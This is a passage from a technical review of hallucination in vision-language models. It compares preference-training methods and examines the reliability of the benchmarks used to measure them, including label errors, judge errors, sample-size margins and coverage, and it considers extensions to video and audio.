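In relative terms, RLAIF-V lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's response-level hallucination rate by 80.7% on Object HalBench but by only 33.7% on MHumanEval, where people judge the responses. For the 12-billion-parameter version, the reductions were 76.8% and 32.4%.

These figures are consistent because Object HalBench counts only objects on its list. Users will encounter every kind of error, so the figure from human evaluation is the better guide to what they will notice.

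An accurate answer can also be less useful. Yu and colleagues built a benchmark called RefoMB, in which GPT-4 compares a model's response with GPT-4V's response to the same question. A score of 50% means the two are equally good. On the 261 test questions, the 12-billion-parameter RLAIF-V model scored 54.8% for trustworthiness and 25.9% overall, so it hallucinated less than GPT-4V but was much less useful. Both scores had risen during training, from 45.4% and 16.5%, so the model had become more useful as well as more accurate.

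Automatic scores are also a poor guide to which individual responses contain the most errors. Li and colleagues compared several scores with the number of hallucinations people found, using 50 images for each of four models. The correlation for object-level CHAIR ranged from −0.32 to 0.04. This is partly because CHAIR measures the share of mentioned objects that are wrong, whereas people counted errors. Using the number of wrong objects instead raised the correlation for LLaVA-1.5 to 0.32, but it stayed near zero or below for the other three models.

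Their own scoring method did better, but its correlations were only 0.22 to 0.33. A benchmark can still rank models correctly if errors in individual scores average out over hundreds of images, but these correlations don't measure whether they do.

### Errors in the benchmarks

Amirloo and colleagues at Apple noticed that most of their models scored between 86% and 88% on POPE, even when their other results improved. They reviewed 100 answers that POPE had marked wrong and found that the label was incorrect or disputable in about 20. One dispute was over whether a vehicle was a car or a truck.

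For a model with 87% accuracy, a fifth of the errors is 2.6 points, so better labels could raise its score to about 90%. The true effect may be smaller, because the audit didn't look for cases where a model's mistake happened to match a wrong label. Either way, a one- or two-point difference between models on POPE means little.

The audit of MMHal-Bench found that its text-only judge could penalise correct detail. For one question about how many people are in an image, the reference answer is four. A model correctly answered four and added that they were a man, a woman and two children. The judge treated this as a hallucination and gave the response 1 out of 6. In another case, the judge missed a side view of a backpack that a model had invented, and gave the response 4.

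Showing the judge the image can change whether training appears to help. After mixed DPO on the POVID data, LLaVA-1.6-7B's score fell from 2.95 to 2.83 with the text-only judge but rose from 2.75 to 3.10 with Amirloo and colleagues' image-aware version.

Yu and colleagues chose a different solution for RefoMB because they found that GPT-4V often misjudged which objects were in an image and how many there were. Their text-only judge reads a description of each image, averaging 706 words, that people have checked and corrected. People agreed with 96 of 100 RefoMB verdicts, compared with 85 of 100 from MMHal-Bench.

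Amirloo and colleagues also found that CHAIR and Object HalBench missed some hallucinations, so they reported coverage instead of the CHAIR scores. Coverage helps identify models whose responses leave out too much, but used alone it can favor models that guess.

### Different scores for the same model

Two papers report quite different results for the same methods on Object HalBench. The table shows the share of responses with a hallucinated object.

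| Model | Yu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.5% | 55.7% |
| POVID | 48.1% | 50.7% |
| HA-DPO | 39.9% | 54.0% |
| RLAIF-V | 10.5% | 16.0% |

Different prompts or decoding settings could have caused the differences, but they would probably also have changed the untrained model's score, which is nearly the same in both papers. Yang and colleagues used the RLHF-V project's evaluation code, with 300 images and greedy decoding for every model, and Yu and colleagues followed the same project in using eight different prompts. With samples of this size, chance might explain the difference for RLAIF-V, but the 14-point difference for HA-DPO is too large to be chance.

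In a third measurement of HA-DPO, Lee first checked that the released weights behaved as they did in the original code. Lee then found that HA-DPO lowered the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 47.2% to 38.6% on one set of images and from 55.2% to 40.2% on another. These results are closer to the improvement that Yu and colleagues report than to those of Yang and colleagues, who found that HA-DPO behaved almost like the model before preference training. The HA-DPO weights come as a separate add-on to LLaVA-1.5, so a loading error could explain Yang and colleagues' result, though this is speculation.

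Both papers also list LLaVA-RLHF beside LLaVA-1.5, but LLaVA-RLHF starts from an older base model, so neither comparison isolates the effect of its training. Yu and colleagues also compare models of different sizes, a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-RLHF and a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. The scores therefore don't show whether the training reduced hallucination, as Yu and colleagues' 38.1% for LLaVA-RLHF might suggest, or increased it, as Yang and colleagues' 58.0% for the smaller version might suggest.

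The choice of test images can affect the hallucination rate as much as the training method does. In Lee's experiments, the untrained model's rate was eight points higher on the second set of 500 images than on the first, with the same prompt and greedy decoding. The next table gives the 95% margin of error for a model with a true rate of 50%.

| Benchmark | Responses | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
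| Object HalBench, reduced version | 50 | ±14 points |
| MMHal-Bench | 96 | ±10 points |
| MHumanEval | 146 | ±8 points |
| Object HalBench | 300 | ±6 points |
| AMBER, descriptions | 1,004 | ±3 points |

Comparing two models on the same images is more precise than these margins suggest, because a difficult image tends to affect both models. To avoid confusion, Yang and colleagues left out published results based on only 50 images.

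### What a fair test needs

A fair test should compare models at equal coverage, not just equal length. This takes little extra work with greedy decoding, which any test of a decoding method needs anyway. Lee shows that one run of the untrained model is enough to work out what it would have written at every earlier stopping point.

Test images should also differ from the training images. COCO photographs appear in LLaVA's training data, in several preference datasets, and in the CHAIR, POPE and Object HalBench benchmarks. A model could therefore improve more on these benchmarks than on other kinds of image.

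CEDI, Li and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, addresses several of these problems. It uses images from COCO, Visual Genome and ADE20K. GPT-4o writes a realistic situation for each image and holds a conversation about it with the model being tested. Some questions are about plausible but absent objects, and others rest on a false premise, such as asking what a man is eating with when there is no man. A program then compares the objects, attributes and relations in the replies with the image's annotations.

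These conversations expose many errors that captions don't. Human annotators found hallucinations in 38.3% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's sentences in CEDI, compared with 18.3% in its captions. Of the four methods for reducing hallucination that Li and colleagues tested, only RLAIF-V consistently helped. This agrees with Lee's finding that RLAIF-V kept the largest gain at equal coverage.

Repeated runs are necessary because both the model and the judge can be inconsistent. Over three runs, CEDI's scores varied by less than 1% of their average, while those from MMHal-Bench's judge varied much more.

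Human evaluations also need repeating, because their results can conflict. In CEDI's human evaluation of captions, 44.7% of sentences contained a hallucination when LLaVA-1.5 used the decoding method OPERA, more than twice the rate without it. On MHumanEval, people had found slightly fewer responses with hallucinations when the model used OPERA.

CEDI still doesn't compare models at equal coverage. It reports coverage separately, but its main score combines invented content with missing content. Its questions also depend on the model's earlier replies, so two models don't get exactly the same questions. Lee's test controls for coverage, but unlike CEDI it has no human judges and counts only objects. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* names a human evaluation at equal length as its most important missing control, but Lee's results suggest matching coverage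 instead of length.

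## Do the gains hold on newer models, video and audio?

Preference training can still reduce hallucination in open models from 2025 and 2026, but less reliably than in LLaVA-1.5. Some methods work about as well on the newer models as on LLaVA-1.5, while others lose much of their effect. On Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model, plain DPO reduced hallucination barely more than supervised fine-tuning. These results all come from images and from models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about video, audio or the largest models.

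### The same methods on old and new models

Five preference methods have AMBER results on both LLaVA-1.5-7B and a newer model. One of them, C²-DPO, comes from Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*. It gives the model an accurate caption along with the image, and adds a loss that compares the margin between the two responses with and without the caption:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{context}} = -\log \sigma\big(\Delta_{\text{with caption}} - \Delta_{\text{without caption}}\big)$$

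The loss falls when the caption strengthens the model's preference for the accurate response. The method also applies DPO without the caption, so the model can't lower this loss just by doing worse when the caption is missing.

The table gives each method's AMBER hallucination rate before and after training, with the proportional reduction in brackets.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
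| mDPO | 34.7% → 24.5% (29%) | Qwen3-VL-8B: 60.5% → 43.6% (28%) |
| On-policy alignment DPO | 34.7% → 11.6% (67%) | Qwen3-VL-8B: 60.5% → 51.5% (15%) |
| P²-DPO | 36.4% → 26.7% (27%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: 29.0% → 24.9% (14%) |
| C²-DPO | 35.5% → 13.8% (61%) | Qwen2-VL-2B: 35.5% → 16.1% (55%) |
| UE-DPO | 34.7% → 17.4% (50%) | Qwen2.5-VL-3B: 44.4% → 14.7% (67%) |

The gain shrank a lot for two methods, stayed about the same for two and grew for UE-DPO. The comparisons for mDPO and on-policy alignment DPO are the roughest, because the Qwen3-VL results come from the SARGO paper and the LLaVA-1.5 results from elsewhere. Both methods also lowered coverage on Qwen3-VL-8B, mDPO by about 6 points and on-policy alignment DPO by 3.

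Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B in *P²-DPO*, but the rate fell only from 39.1% to 38.2%. Their LLaVA-1.5 result is uncertain because another table gives the trained model's rate as 29.3% instead of 26.7%.

The P²-DPO and UE-DPO papers report different results for plain DPO, though both used the human-corrected RLHF-V pairs to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The hallucination rate rose from 39.1% to 39.5% in the P²-DPO paper and fell from 44.4% to 22.6% in the UE-DPO paper by Zhang and colleagues.

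The two papers' results also differ on LLaVA-1.5-7B, where plain DPO lowered the rate by 2 points in one paper and by 12 in the other, so the newer base model is probably not the cause. Training settings, such as the learning rate or the number of passes through the data, are a more likely explanation. A weak result on a newer model may therefore be due to weak training.

Model size has a similarly mixed effect. UE-DPO at least halved the AMBER rate for both sizes of LLaVA-1.5. AVES-DPO, which trains on the model's own corrected captions, lowered it by 61% for the 7-billion-parameter version and by 43% for the 13-billion-parameter version. The larger model's score on MME, a benchmark of general ability, also fell from 1,528 to 1,364, while the smaller model's rose from 1,456 to 1,491.

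Lim and colleagues suggest that the larger model became too cautious on questions that require outside knowledge, but that doesn't easily explain why its score for reading text fell from 132.5 to 72.5. They also trained it with a higher learning rate and half the batch size, which could have caused some of the damage.

### Newer models do not always start lower

Newer models often hallucinate no less than older ones on the usual benchmarks before preference training, so they don't necessarily have less room to improve. Qwen3-VL-8B starts with a far higher hallucination rate on AMBER than LLaVA-1.5-7B, but it also covers 75% of the annotated objects, compared with 52%, which gives it more chances to make an error.

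Newer models also make some of the same errors as LLaVA-1.5. The HII-DPO paper describes a test set of about 800 images, each with one object masked. Yang and colleagues kept an image only if every model they used, including LLaVA-1.5 and several from the Qwen family, mentioned the missing object in at least five of ten descriptions. The set shows that models of different ages and designs fill in the same missing objects, such as a sink in a kitchen. It doesn't measure how common this error is, because they chose the images for causing it.

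When a newer model starts with a lower hallucination rate, a smaller drop in percentage points can be an equally large proportional reduction. C²-DPO lowered the response-level rate on Object HalBench from 52.7% to 4.8% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and from 16.1% to 1.6% for Qwen2-VL-2B. These drops of 48 and 14.5 points are both reductions of about 90%.

Such low rates leave little room to compare methods. Ko and colleagues report that C²-DPO reduces hallucination on Qwen2-VL-2B by 36% relative to an earlier preference method, which had a rate of 2.5%. If the test used the usual 300 responses, the difference is about three of them. Accuracy on HallusionBench, which asks questions about misleading images, was only one point higher than for the model before preference training.

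Developers may also have used preference training before releasing a model. The "before" score would then already include any benefit, so a second round would have less to add.

### DPO and fine-tuning on a 2026 model

Cui, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *DreamRealm*, offer the most direct comparison of training methods on a recent model. Their method edits an image so that the model's wrong answer becomes correct:

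1. The model answers questions about images. When it gets one wrong, the method samples more answers and varies their details to find other likely errors.
2. An image generator, GPT-Image-2, edits the picture to match each selected error, changing as little else as possible.
3. Another model checks each edit, and people review the ones that pass.
4. The model learns to match each answer to the right image.

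Suppose the model says that the bicycle in the park photograph is blue. The generator paints the bicycle blue, which gives two images and two answers. Let $s(\text{image}, \text{answer})$ be the answer's average log-probability per token. For the original photograph, the training loss, called RealmMatch, includes two comparisons:

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(\text{original}, \text{red}) - s(\text{original}, \text{blue})\big)$$

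$$-\log \sigma\big(s(\text{original}, \text{red}) - s(\text{edited}, \text{red})\big)$$

The first teaches the model to choose the right answer for the image, much like DPO without a reference model, and the second teaches it to choose the right image for the answer. RealmMatch makes the same comparisons for the edited photograph and adds supervised fine-tuning on the correct matches.

| Model | Object HalBench, responses | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | HallusionBench accuracy |
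|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30.3% → 8.7% | 47.9% → 27.1% | 71.6% → 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13.3% → 11.7% | 38.5% → 30.2% | 61.3% → 73.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 12.0% → 15.3% | 34.4% → 27.1% | 71.0% → 74.2% |

All three models improved on MMHal-Bench and HallusionBench, but only Qwen3.5-9B improved much on Object HalBench. It had the highest hallucination rate on that benchmark before training, and probably the most training data. It trained on 27,038 of the dataset's 43,483 edited examples, so unless the models shared examples, the other two trained on about 16,400 in total.

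Cui and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B on the same data with other methods. In a further run, they used supervised fine-tuning on only the unedited images.

| Training | Object HalBench, responses | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | HallusionBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 47.9% | 71.6% |
| Fine-tuning, original images only | 11.0% | 35.4% | 62.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 12.3% | 35.4% | 74.7% |
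| DPO | 11.3% | 34.4% | 69.1% |
| GRPO | 15.7% | 30.2% | 75.4% |
| RealmMatch | 8.7% | 27.1% | 80.0% |

DPO outperformed supervised fine-tuning by three captions out of 300 on Object HalBench and one question out of 96 on MMHal-Bench. On HallusionBench, DPO made the model less accurate, while supervised fine-tuning made it more accurate. These results agree with the earlier evidence that supervised fine-tuning often accounts for much of the improvement seen with preference methods.

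Fine-tuning on the original images alone achieved about nine-tenths of RealmMatch's reduction in hallucination on Object HalBench, but lowered HallusionBench accuracy by more than 9 points. The model may have learned to write shorter descriptions. Cui and colleagues report neither description length nor coverage, so their Object HalBench results are weak evidence that the model recognizes objects better. RealmMatch's gains on HallusionBench are more convincing, because a model can't answer its questions correctly just by writing less.

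Two earlier methods were also tested on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. FINER uses DPO with questions that contain subtle false details, and MED uses supervised fine-tuning on pairs of edited images.

| Training | Object HalBench, responses | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | HallusionBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 38.5% | 61.3% |
| FINER (DPO) | 19.3% | 32.3% | 65.0% |
| MED (fine-tuning) | 9.0% | 31.3% | 63.2% |

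FINER focuses on questions, which may explain why it helped on both question benchmarks but not with free descriptions. MED reduced hallucination on both kinds of task without using preference pairs.

Edited images cost more than pairs of sampled responses. GPT-Image-2 costs 0.35 yuan per image, and Cui and colleagues kept 43,483 of about 137,000 successful edits, so each accepted image cost at least 1.10 yuan to generate. That is roughly 16 cents at 7 yuan to the dollar, compared with 2 to 5 cents for a pair made with RLAIF-V. Human review adds little to the cost because reviewers checked about 500 images an hour.

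### Scores on yes-or-no questions

Plain DPO has lowered accuracy in several tests on newer models. The next table combines these results with those from Long and colleagues and from Huang and colleagues, which appeared in earlier sections. Almost all the questions are yes-or-no.

| Study | Newer model | Benchmark and measure | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UE-DPO | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | AMBER, accuracy | 90.0 | 86.2 |
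| P²-DPO | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | POPE, F1 | 88.0 | 88.5 |
| Long and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | AMBER, accuracy | 83.9 | 71.8 |
| P²-DPO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | POPE, F1 | 86.9 | 87.2 |
| Huang and colleagues | InternVL3-14B | POPE, score | 88.5 | 86.9 |
| DreamRealm | Qwen3.5-9B | HallusionBench, accuracy | 71.6 | 69.1 |
| DreamRealm | Qwen3.5-9B | AMBER, accuracy | 88.3 | 89.5 |

The two POPE increases come from the P²-DPO paper, where plain DPO barely changed the hallucination rate, so they may show only that very light training does little harm. Both are increases in F1, which can rise while accuracy falls. In the UE-DPO paper, plain DPO raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's F1 on AMBER from 86.0 to 88.9 but lowered its accuracy.

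The UE-DPO paper attributes the method's loss of accuracy to the model answering yes less often, which makes it miss objects that are present. That caution can help a weaker model. With UE-DPO, AMBER accuracy rose from 71.7% to 79.1% for LLaVA-1.5-7B but fell from 90.0% to 85.1% for the newer Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

### Hallucination in longer conversations

Li and colleagues' CEDI benchmark tests models in conversation, a setting closer to ordinary use. Human annotators found hallucinations in 26.6% of InternVL3-8B's sentences and 38.3% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's. The newer model led by only about 3 points on single captions, so caption tests may understate its progress. Every annotated conversation with either model still contained at least one hallucination.

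Errors also become more common after a conversation begins. When models could see their earlier replies, about 26% of the objects they mentioned at the start were not in the annotations. The rate rose to between 30% and 32% within the first third of the conversation, then levelled off at around 30%. When models saw each question without the earlier conversation, the rate stayed between 21% and 25% after the opening turns.

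Earlier replies therefore seem to cause part of the problem. When models could see them, they repeated and extended their own claims and mentioned fewer of the real objects. Models also changed correct attributes when the examiner asked about them again. Questions with a false premise had the highest error rate. Most single-caption tests would miss these failures, and so would a preference dataset made only from captions.

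Larger models did not consistently hallucinate less. Larger versions of InternVL2.5 and LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated about as much as smaller ones or slightly less. Qwen2.5-VL became substantially worse with size, and its 32-billion-parameter version scored worst on three measures. Larger models may describe more detail without being more accurate. The scoring could also exaggerate the problem, because an accurate detail counts as a hallucination if the annotators left it out.

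CEDI's main score has a related weakness. It counts the changes needed to turn the content of a model's replies into the annotations, so long replies tend to score worse. On COCO images, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 91, better than the 2025 models Qwen2.5-VL-7B (131) and Gemma-3-12B (144). GPT-4o, from 2024, scored best (61), ahead of the 2026 model GPT-5.4 mini (81). The newer models' worse scores are therefore poor evidence that they see less accurately.

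Li and colleagues also tested four methods for reducing hallucination on 200 images, comparing each with its own base model.

| Method | Base model | Preference training? | Result in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Yes | Consistently less hallucination |
| SENTINEL | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Yes | No consistent reduction |
| OPERA | LLaVA-1.5-7B | No, changes decoding | No consistent reduction |
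| REVERSE | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | No, revises uncertain text | No consistent reduction |

The only success was RLAIF-V, on the oldest base model, and SENTINEL had no clear benefit on a newer one. The difference may come from the methods rather than the base models. SENTINEL trains on pairs of sentences that follow the same opening text, and only the rejected sentence mentions an absent object. When Lim and colleagues retested it on LLaVA-1.5-7B, it cut the Object HalBench rate from 51.4% to 12.6% but left the MMHal-Bench rate almost unchanged (57% before and 58% after). SENTINEL may therefore help mainly with objects in descriptions, whichever model it trains. Testing both methods on the same newer model would show whether the method or the base model explains the difference.

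### What would change for video and audio

None of these experiments tests whether preference training reduces hallucination in video or audio. The human-labelled MM-RLHF dataset includes about 4,000 video questions, but the two benchmarks that measured its effect on hallucination, MMHal-Bench and Object HalBench, use only still images. Ko and colleagues expect C²-DPO to extend to other kinds of input, since it needs only a full and a degraded version of the input, but they leave this for future work.

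Image comparisons like mDPO's would need some redesign for video. mDPO crops a photograph so that it no longer supports the caption, but cropping one frame in a video of a dog in a park would leave the dog visible in all the others. Some errors would also concern the order of events, such as whether a man threw a frisbee before or after the dog ran. Targeting those errors would require a rejected clip that shows the same frames in a different order.

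With sound, a model could take another shortcut and report barking just because it sees a dog. A useful comparison would keep the picture the same and remove the bark from the soundtrack. Object boxes and image captions don't record what is audible, so checking the label would require a person to listen to the clip or a model that recognises sounds reliably.

Video also takes more computation. At LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens per image, 16 frames would take 9,216 tokens unless the model compressed them. A method like mDPO would process a clip of that length three times for every preference pair, not counting passes through the reference model.
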